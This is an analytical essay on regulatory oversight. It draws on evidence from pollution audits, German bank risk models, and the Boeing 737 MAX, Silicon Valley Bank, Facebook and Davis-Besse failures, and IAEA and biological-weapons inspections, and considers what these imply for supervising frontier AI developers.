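Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce pollution. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to make changes at the source, such as using less of a chemical. The result is encouraging because some planning laws, like the one in Massachusetts, demand very little.

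States chose whether to pass these laws, so those that did may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter officials or more worried residents. Bennear could compare changes over time, which accounts for fixed differences between plants but not for a new campaign that began in the same year as the law. The benefits may also fade, because a plant that reviews its processes for the first time will probably find the cheapest improvements first, and its later plans may achieve less.

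A more awkward problem is that the plants reported their own releases. If planning taught managers to count chemicals differently, reported releases could change even if actual pollution did not. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of similar state programmes, found that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators could verify them. A rise in reported pollution might therefore mean that a programme had led plants to report more honestly.

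Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think management-based strategies deserve more attention because they can work, but doubt that the results will be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

### Banks that measure their own risk

From 2007, German banks could apply to use their own statistical models to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they needed for each loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks, 45 of which applied. Those 45 were mostly very large and made about half the loans in the sample.

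Supervisors examined each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Because approvals took time, the same bank had some loans under the new system and others under the old one. It estimated the chance of default for both, but a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed only under the new system.

Many companies borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had already moved the loan to the new system while the other had not yet done so. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower at the bank that had moved the loan, where it affected capital. Since the borrower and the year were the same, neither the company's finances nor the economy can explain the gap. Behn and colleagues found it even after allowing for differences between the banks.

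For loans under the new system, the average estimated chance of default was 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still under the old system, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis affected both groups, so it doesn't explain why banks underestimated defaults in only one.

The errors were largest for the loans the banks rated safest, where a slightly lower risk estimate greatly reduces the capital a bank needs. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted, almost nine times as many. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital,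 an increase of 76 per cent on the unsecured part of these loans.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent. This suggests that someone at the banks understood the risk, though interest figures were available for only a small part of the sample.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. The estimated risk of existing loans didn't suddenly drop when they moved to the new system, but the underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. This may have been because lenders stopped including unfavourable impressions in the calculation, such as doubts about a borrower's management that don't appear in its accounts. Recording such doubts improved the bank's own estimates, but after the reform it also cost the bank money. The models that supervisors approved were, if anything, better than the others at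 telling good borrowers from bad ones, so the approvals weren't obviously careless. But the supervisors had tested the models before lenders' incentives changed.

### The five studies compared

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, 2013 | 233 Indian plants with assigned, centrally paid and re-checked auditors; 240 under the old system | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%; pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations | Four changes at once; lasted two years |
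| Duflo and colleagues, 2018 | Indian plants with twice as many inspections, the extra ones random; plants with the usual number; 960 in all | Compliance rose only slightly; in a model, chosen inspections do three times as much as random ones | The threefold figure is a simulation |
| Levine and colleagues, 2012 | 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces; 409 similar ones not picked | 9% fewer injuries; 26% lower compensation costs | Firms with a single plant |
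| Bennear, 2007 | About 31,000 American plants, some in the 14 states with planning laws | Larger falls in toxic releases where plants had to plan | States chose their own laws; plants reported their own releases |
| Behn and colleagues, 2021 | Loans by 45 German banks, with and without capital based on the bank's own estimate | Estimated default risk 22–29% lower when it affected capital | No random assignment; interest rates known for few loans |

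### How much of this applies to AI companies

The bank study is probably the closest match to frontier AI. The banks were large and technically skilled, and they built complicated models that supervisors had trouble checking. A frontier developer also assesses its own risk, and it may have to add safeguards or delay a release if it judges a model dangerous, so it has a similar reason to leave out doubts that are hard to quantify.

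But an AI regulator would find it much harder to discover that developers' risk estimates were too low. The German banks had more than a thousand defaults a year on these loans, enough to show that their estimates were too low. Suppose ten AI developers each report a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true figure is 1 per cent. If the risks are independent, there is about a 61 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens in the first five years, in which case the regulator could not tell from the record that the estimates were ten times too low.

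Rare accidents also make it hard to measure whether a rule is working. If each of the ten developers had a one in twenty chance of a serious accident every year, there would be an average of 2.5 accidents across the industry in five years. An inspection programme as effective as California's, which cut injuries by 9 per cent, would prevent less than a quarter of one accident in that time. No statistical method could distinguish that effect from chance. Regulators could count near misses instead, but they would then depend on companies to notice and report them, and a better programme might increase the number reported.

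Gujarat's auditors had a conflict of interest because the plants they audited hired and paid them. The same conflict could arise in any industry, but the audit trial's remedy is harder to copy because it depended on a second team repeating the measurements. An AI evaluator can repeat another's test for dangerous abilities if the developer keeps the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings. Nobody can repeat an interview with a worried engineer in the same way, or check with an instrument whether a security plan is adequate. If pay depended on the tests that a second team could repeat, auditors might neglect the rest of their work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

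Assigning auditors at random was easy in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields might stay with a client for more than a year, because they need time to learn how it works. They add that a few large audit firms with reputations to protect may be more honest than many small ones, but that in the United States this hasn't been enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

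Honest reports would help only if someone acted on them. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once, so plants had good reason to care what auditors wrote. California's fines are small and give a frontier developer much less reason to care what an auditor writes.

The inspection trial applies less directly to AI because Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and must decide which ones to visit. A regulator with ten AI developers can visit them all, but must decide which logs, test results and internal systems to open. The Indian results suggest letting experienced inspectors follow their suspicions, but Gujarat's officials had dealt with the same plants for years. New AI inspectors would know little beyond what the companies told them. They should probably check some records at random, even if this finds fewer problems per visit,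 because inspectors who look only where they expect trouble can't learn what they are missing.

Bennear's study offers the weakest support for the AI laws that resemble the rules it examined. A plan to use less solvent can save a factory money because the factory buys less of it, but an AI developer that spends another month on testing usually loses money, at least in the short run. Factories could also measure their chemical releases in pounds, while nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that a model gets out of control.

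Critics could reasonably object to using any of these studies. Many people at AI companies worry about the dangers of their own work and might report honestly even when doing so harms the company. Journalists also pay far more attention to these companies than to a textile plant in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, or even to environmental regulation in other countries. There is little reason to expect that false reports are as common among AI auditors as they were in Gujarat, or that changing who pays the auditors would cut them by 80 per cent.

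Governments still have to decide who chooses and pays an AI company's auditor, even if they decide to leave it to the company. No trial shows that letting the company choose and pay works for AI, and the best trial of that arrangement in another industry found widespread false reporting. Relying on good intentions is also risky, because Behn and colleagues found biased estimates in Germany without finding that anyone had set out to cheat. It seems reasonable to use the studies to identify which arrangements are likely to go wrong, but to ignore the exact percentages.

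Regulators could get better evidence by running trials on individual models instead of whole companies. If ten developers each released six models a year, officials could assign evaluators at random to 30 of the 60 models and let the developers choose evaluators for the other 30. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests in each group. Officials would need the companies' cooperation or a law that required it. Within a year or two, they would have some idea whether developers choose more lenient evaluators, but they would still not know whether stricter evaluators prevented any catastrophes.

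## Inquiries into failures at closely supervised companies

Statistics can show that auditors often file false reports, but rarely how a particular warning failed to reach a regulator. Official inquiries can sometimes show this, because investigators read internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook and the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant all failed while officials or outside assessors were checking their work.

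A supervisor can fail in three ways. It may miss a fact because nobody reports it and nobody looks for it. It may see the fact without understanding what it means. Or it may understand the danger and still not act in time. Better access to a company helps mainly with the first of these, so it matters which of them allowed each failure to happen.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed minutes after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down, without any command from the pilots. On each flight, a faulty sensor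 gave a false reading of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but the law lets it delegate some of the checking to qualified people outside government. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees whose members decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an airliner's design met the rules, while Boeing paid their salaries. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors identified in the House report.

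The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and covered five Boeing models. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA had the power to examine any part of the design, but most of what its engineers knew about it came from Boeing's certification documents.

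The rule on changed products directed attention away from the problem. The MAX was a new version of a plane first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affected, met the regulations. The sensors affected MCAS, but nobody had to examine how, because Boeing hadn't changed the sensors and MCAS didn't affect them. Members of the review recommended that the FAA also look at areas "affecting a change". They found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, though they questioned whether the plane complied with several others.

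Boeing knew that MCAS had changed a great deal during development. Its engineers first designed the system for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after test flights showed that the plane behaved unacceptably near a stall. The low-speed settings appeared in Revision D of the software requirements, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. The last safety analysis the reviewers could find covered Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis.

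Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move only about one degree. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The reviewers found no study that supported the figure even for test pilots, and they found several in which ordinary pilots took much longer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

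The FAA knew about MCAS, but Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered across many documents sent to different groups of officials. A summary of the hazards arrived too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The draft manual for flight crews also stopped mentioning MCAS, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training didn't fully understand what the software did. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated those too.

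The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA might have given the agency the details it lacked. But an employee with a question had to try to settle it inside the unit first, and had to write a summary of any conversation with the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that some of these employees had worked under undue pressure. The review didn't object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Its members believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate study of this new use of the stabilizer, and that safer design changes would have followed. That is a reasonable guess, but they made it after two crashes, when they already knew which system to examine.

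In its later review of the plane, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to limit how often MCAS could act. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on the agency's behalf.

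California's law and Europe's Code of Practice mostly leave AI developers to judge when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Boeing made a similar judgment about MCAS at low speed and got it wrong.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve assigns a standing team of examiners to each large bank it supervises, and some bank regulators keep examiners permanently in the offices of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's examiners can read internal reports and question managers all year round. They also rate the bank and issue formal findings that its managers must address. They were therefore in a much better position to understand Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) than the FAA's engineers were to understand MCAS.

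SVB took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The two amounts came to about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

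The rules that applied to SVB depended on its size. It grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, but the rules for larger banks had long transition periods. SVB passed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021 and wouldn't have faced its first official stress test until 2024. Until early 2021, examiners had judged it by standards meant for smaller banks. One common measure was the share of "core deposits", a category that leaves out some less stable kinds of funding. SVB looked safe by this measure, although much of its money came from large uninsured accounts that customers could empty in a day.

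Silicon Valley Bank's managers had plenty of warning. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had broken its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with a breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis, and managers switched to more generous assumptions.

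Examiners had seen many of these weaknesses. The Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings to SVB from 2019 on, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* records that in November 2021 examiners identified gaps in SVB's plan for raising emergency cash. SVB had only partly fixed them when it closed. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations but made no formal finding until November 2022. SVB broke a federal regulation when it failed the cash tests. This should have led to a demand for immediate action, but the examiners accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

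They also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement. The draft cited in the Federal Reserve's review is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

Staff gave the reviewers reasons for the delays. They had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they warned SVB to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. SVB's good rating as a smaller bank also made a lower one harder to justify. In November 2021, after staff found six basic weaknesses in its cash planning, they wondered whether they could reasonably lower a rating from that July. Examiners in San Francisco had formal authority over ratings but usually sought Washington's agreement first.

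ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve hired an outside firm in March 2026 to review the failure again. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, later presented preliminary findings from the firm, Starling Advisory Group. According to Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*, staff had identified SVB's bond losses and its dependence on uninsured deposits by March 2022, but thought doing nothing was safer than making a wrong decision. Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*, a Turkish account of the same speech, reports that staff knew or should have known about the problems. That wording leaves open whether staff understood the danger and failed to act, or failed to understand it. The 2023 review also found some failure to understand, since it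 says supervisors "did not fully appreciate" how vulnerable the bank was.

In October 2026, Bowman also said that none of the 54 findings addressed SVB's main financial risks, interest rates and a shortage of cash, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, which lists six findings on cash planning and one on interest-rate models. Perhaps she meant that these findings criticised the bank's plans and models without telling it to hold more cash or fewer long-term bonds. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) made a similar complaint, comparing the supervision to management consulting and arguing that examiners needed to direct their attention better as well as be tough.

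If this criticism is right, officials applying management-based rules to AI could spend years helping a developer improve its safety plan while the danger the plan is supposed to control keeps growing.

The Federal Reserve has since changed how it supervises banks. Bowman's *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation* describes operating principles from October 2025 that focus examiners on serious financial risks. Examination teams now send monthly reports in which they can raise concerns. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a plan to make one leader accountable for supervision in each of five regions. But Bowman has cut staff. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites sources who said that managers had sidelined some examiners after banks complained about them, and that other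 examiners took the new policies as a signal to go easy. If these accounts are right, examiners have one more reason to think that doing nothing is safer.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no examiners at Facebook. It had accused the company of misleading users about privacy, and settled the case with a 20-year order that took effect in 2012. Facebook had to run a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to deal with privacy risks, and hire an independent professional to assess the programme every two years. The assessor had to describe the controls, explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size, and certify that they were working well enough. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. After the first assessment, the FTC received the reports only if it asked for them.

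In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed his app, but Facebook at the time let apps collect information about users' friends, so the data covered up to 87 million people by the company's estimate. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for app developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015 and told those involved to delete the data. Most of the public heard about it in March 2018. Between those dates, PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively.

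An assessor can reach that conclusion honestly if the company decides what counts as a control. Suppose the company's control is a requirement that every app developer accept its data policy. The assessor checks the records of 50 developers picked at random and finds that all of them accepted it. The control works as written, but nobody has checked whether developers obey the policy, whether the company would notice if they didn't, or whether it should give them data about users' friends at all. To find those weaknesses, the assessor would have to start from the ways users could be harmed and look for missing controls.

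The FTC knew too little about Facebook partly because its order required so little, but it could have requested the later reports and questioned their methods. In 2019 it accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The new order required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely mainly on what managers told them. It also let the FTC approve and remove assessors, and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter. Audits of AI developers against their own safety frameworks could have the same flaw as the early Facebook assessments.

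### Inspectors at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. They have offices on site, walk around the plant, read its records and talk to its staff. Resident inspectors were working at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy, while acid ate through the top of the reactor vessel.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if the water escapes through a crack. The NRC allowed no leaks through the vessel itself. It also expected operators to have a programme for finding and preventing acid damage, which is another management-based rule. In August 2001, after inspectors had found cracks at other plants, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year or explain why they could wait.

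FirstEnergy's workers had found rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the vessel head during earlier shutdowns but hadn't cleaned all of them off. Filters in the building around the reactor were also clogging with rust far more often than normal. Resident inspectors knew about the filters and some of the other signs but didn't connect them to corrosion of the vessel. They couldn't check the head while the reactor was running, because it sits under insulation in a highly radioactive area.

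NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling, and the two agreed on a shutdown in February 2002. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. The stainless-steel lining that remained was less than half an inch thick, but it held in the reactor's pressure and no accident followed.

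An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC, so officials had also lacked some of the facts. The NRC ordered regular inspections of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise acid damage.

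### When the industry inspects itself

People who favour close oversight can point to a more successful example in the same industry. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends a team to each plant about every two years, with many members on loan from other plants. An engineer who runs the same kind of pump at their own plant is hard to fool and knows what to ask, so peer review is particularly good at reducing failures of understanding. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer has also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

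The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a body similar to INPO. The nuclear industry's record did improve. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. But INPO was not the only cause. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the spread of competitive electricity markets gave companies more reason to keep reactors running. All American nuclear operators belong to INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO teams were also visiting Davis-Besse while the vessel head was corroding.

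INPO probably helped, but it is much harder to say how much. Keeping its reports confidential may encourage plant managers to be open, but it also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's results. Frontier AI developers have one of the motives that made INPO possible, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules on all of them. But electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. AI developers compete directly and would worry much more about letting a rival's engineers look around.

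### Which fault, and which remedy

| Case | Not seeing | Not understanding | Not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Key details of MCAS missing from documents sent to the FAA | Facts spread among groups; few specialists in how pilots respond | FAA delegated safety documents it had meant to review |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Minor | Risk underestimated while the bank grew; misleading measure of stable deposits | Late downgrades; enforcement agreement never delivered |
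| Facebook | Assessments covered controls that the company described | Proof that controls existed taken as proof of privacy | FTC did not need to receive later reports and could have asked for more |
| Davis-Besse | False statements; vessel head out of sight | Clogged filters not connected to corrosion | Inspection postponed |

The entries involve some judgment, and most of the failures had more than one cause. Still, SVB is a counterexample to the idea that regulators mainly need more information. Its examiners were already waiting for more evidence before they acted, so an extra thousand pages from the bank might have slowed them further. They needed a deadline and somebody with clear authority to decide. The FAA did need fuller information about MCAS, and the NRC needed someone to ask what several minor oddities at Davis-Besse had in common.

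New powers to access AI companies' information could therefore achieve little on their own. If the EU's AI Office obtained every log of a developer's internal agents, its small safety staff would still have to notice the few lines that mattered, then persuade their superiors to confront a large company over something that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Officials could decide in advance what would trigger action, such as a developer's failure to deliver a promised safeguard within 60 days. Fixed triggers would sometimes lead to action over something harmless, but officials could act without first proving that disaster was coming.

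### Why inquiries make supervision look bad

An inquiry into a bank failure can show how that bank failed, but not how often the same weakness leads to failure, because governments rarely investigate banks that survive. Suppose examiners delay action at 30 banks out of 100, and one of the 30 collapses. Investigators will find the delay and probably call it a cause. Nobody will investigate the other 29, where the delay did no visible harm, or the banks that examiners quietly saved.

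Anyone who read only the inquiries would get too gloomy an impression of delegated certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that, despite the two crashes, American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers throughout that time. That record doesn't excuse what happened with MCAS.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a bank run, an examiner's note about uninsured deposits stands out from hundreds of others. The 2023 review of SVB acknowledged that it is "quite difficult" to separate the causes of a single event. But it also reported that SVB had about three times as many open findings as similar banks, so examiners had some reason at the time to think it was unusual.

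The investigators may also have interests of their own. Democratic staff wrote the House report on Boeing. The FAA commissioned the technical review, though the FAA members of its team had not worked on certifying the MAX. The Federal Reserve's first review of SVB blamed an earlier loosening of its rules, while Bowman, who wants examiners to concentrate on fewer risks, has used the later review to support her position. Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. Bowman herself pointed out that an outside party lacks the full supervisory record and can't interview staff at length, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023).

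A conclusion deserves more weight when investigators with different interests reach it. House Democrats and the FAA's own technical review each found that FAA oversight of MCAS had been inadequate, and both reviews of SVB found that examiners acted too slowly. Investigators disagree more about who was to blame and whether rules should be stricter. An AI regulator could reduce the bias towards disasters by also investigating near misses and a random sample of cases where nothing went wrong, asking the same questions in each. It would then have some idea how often a missing document or a late decision is harmless.

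## What international inspectors have learned about undeclared activity

Weapons inspectors often don't know where to look, because a government that is breaking a treaty leaves the forbidden work off the list it gives them. An inspector with a list of 40 drums of uranium can count and weigh the drums to check that the list is correct. But the count would be the same if the government kept ten more drums in a building across town, so counting can't show that the list is complete. AI regulators have the same difficulty with models that companies use only on their own computers.

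### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as they promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). These checks, known as safeguards, rely mainly on accounting. Each country must keep accounts of its nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies and containers of powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the country's declaration and the plant operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Seals and cameras help them track material between visits.

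Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a figure called the significant quantity. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think these figures are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide both by about eight, which would cut the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram.

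Accounting has limits even when nobody lies. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent is 8 kilograms, which is a significant quantity. Still, inspectors know what they are measuring and roughly how much of it makes a bomb, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium to work. Training compute, the closest equivalent in AI, has no such fixed link to danger.

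### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites every year. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme that the annual visits had left "virtually undetected", as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) put it in a report for the US Congress. The programme included uranium enrichment that Iraq expected to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s, according to a history on exportcontrols.info.

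Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes a complete second set of nuclear facilities near the ones Iraq had declared. At the Tuwaitha research centre, which inspectors visited, Iraq did much of its secret work in buildings it hadn't declared. According to CBRNE Central, inspectors weren't allowed to use press reports, even though some had described Iraqi nuclear smuggling. They could work only from Iraq's declarations and their own inspections.

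In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the assumption that countries would keep their promises, so inspectors needed to check only what countries declared. His account of the postwar period is also useful because the UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, see any document and question anyone.

Even with these powers, the work took years. Iraq had destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, and inspectors later dug in the desert to find out what it had buried. Surprise visits helped, as did wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles of nuclear material. Until August 1995, Iraq usually offered inspectors one spokesperson for each technical subject. That month, the general who had supervised the weapons programmes left the country. Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over large quantities of documents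 and let inspectors meet the people who had done the work.

The inspectors had staffing problems as well. The IAEA team began with three professionals, and after departures at the end of 1993, only its leader remained from the original group. The newcomers had to relearn much of what the team had known. An AI regulator that loses staff to better-paid jobs could lose knowledge in the same way.

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In between, the IAEA had satellite images, which couldn't show what happened inside buildings, and defectors' stories, which were hard to check. By March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, had reason to defend its work, but American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found nothing to contradict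 its assessment. Close inspection can therefore provide good evidence that something isn't happening. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and no government with a leading AI company is likely to accept such close inspection.

### Making silence count

In 1997, IAEA members adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a broader agreement that each country can choose to sign. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists what it added. Countries that sign must provide information on every stage of their nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research that uses no nuclear material. They must also report the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and can take environmental samples in more places.

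These measures give inspectors partial information about the same activity from several sources. A country might hide a centrifuge hall but forget that another country reported exporting the parts. The rules also make it harder to leave things out. Under the US arrangements described in NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), declarations are due every year by 15 May, and a site with no changes must declare that it has none. Anyone concealing a change therefore has to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission.

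An AI law could borrow this idea by requiring every large developer to list all its internal models above a certain size each quarter, or to declare that it has none. Officials would still need a way to catch false declarations, but they would no longer have to know that an internal model existed before asking about it.

The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. Kerr and Nikitin counted 148 countries that had signed one by October 2017. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the countries of most concern can refuse the most intrusive inspections.

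### Checking a fact without learning a secret

Countries have long worried that nuclear inspectors would learn their companies' secrets. In the 1960s, the United States offered to accept safeguards at its own civilian plants, partly to show that safeguards wouldn't put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes this offer as critical to persuading Germany and Japan to accept the NPT.

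Under the Additional Protocol's rules for managed access, the host can limit what inspectors see but must still let them answer the question they came to settle. Suppose inspectors suspect a factory is secretly enriching uranium, and the owner wants to protect a new way of making aircraft parts. The owner can cover the machines and switch off the screens while inspectors wipe the floors and air ducts. If the wipes contain no enriched uranium, the inspectors have good evidence that nobody is enriching it there, and they still don't know how the factory makes its parts. American law also keeps financial data, among other things, out of these inspections unless the protocol requires it, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

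Inspectors can detect undeclared enrichment without learning the owner's secrets because enriched uranium leaves traces unrelated to them. At an AI company, the training method may be both the secret and what inspectors need to check. Software could run an agreed test on a model inside the company's computers and give inspectors only the score. But inspectors would also need to know that the company had supplied the right model and had no stronger one elsewhere.

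### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol with declarations and site visits. On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told them that the United States would not support the draft and that no changes could fix it.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Chemical weapons were easier to control because only a limited number of recognisable plants made the main ingredients, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be used for weapons work. Inspectors would visit a few sites from an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

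Mahley also thought visits would put American biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. The size of a plant could reveal how much a company expected to sell, and the layout of its equipment could show how it kept costs down. If the company hid these details from inspectors, as the draft allowed, a rival or a hostile government could claim it was hiding weapons. Managed access has this problem in general, because an innocent company with many secrets may look much like a guilty one.

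Others thought the draft protected companies well enough. The Arms Control Association argued before the decision that the text was generous to the United States on every point Washington considered critical. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that other countries saw the draft as flawed but reasonably balanced. Biotechnology and drug companies were among the draft's strongest opponents, according to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biologicalweapons*. Mahley's doubts about catching cheats would have applied even if companies had nothing to protect, so it is hard to say how much their lobbying mattered. The chairman saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

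Sites that train the largest AI models are easier to find than biology laboratories because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspectorate could probably list most of them. But a data centre, like a biology laboratory, can use the same equipment for harmless or dangerous work.

### What inspectors could check in a data centre

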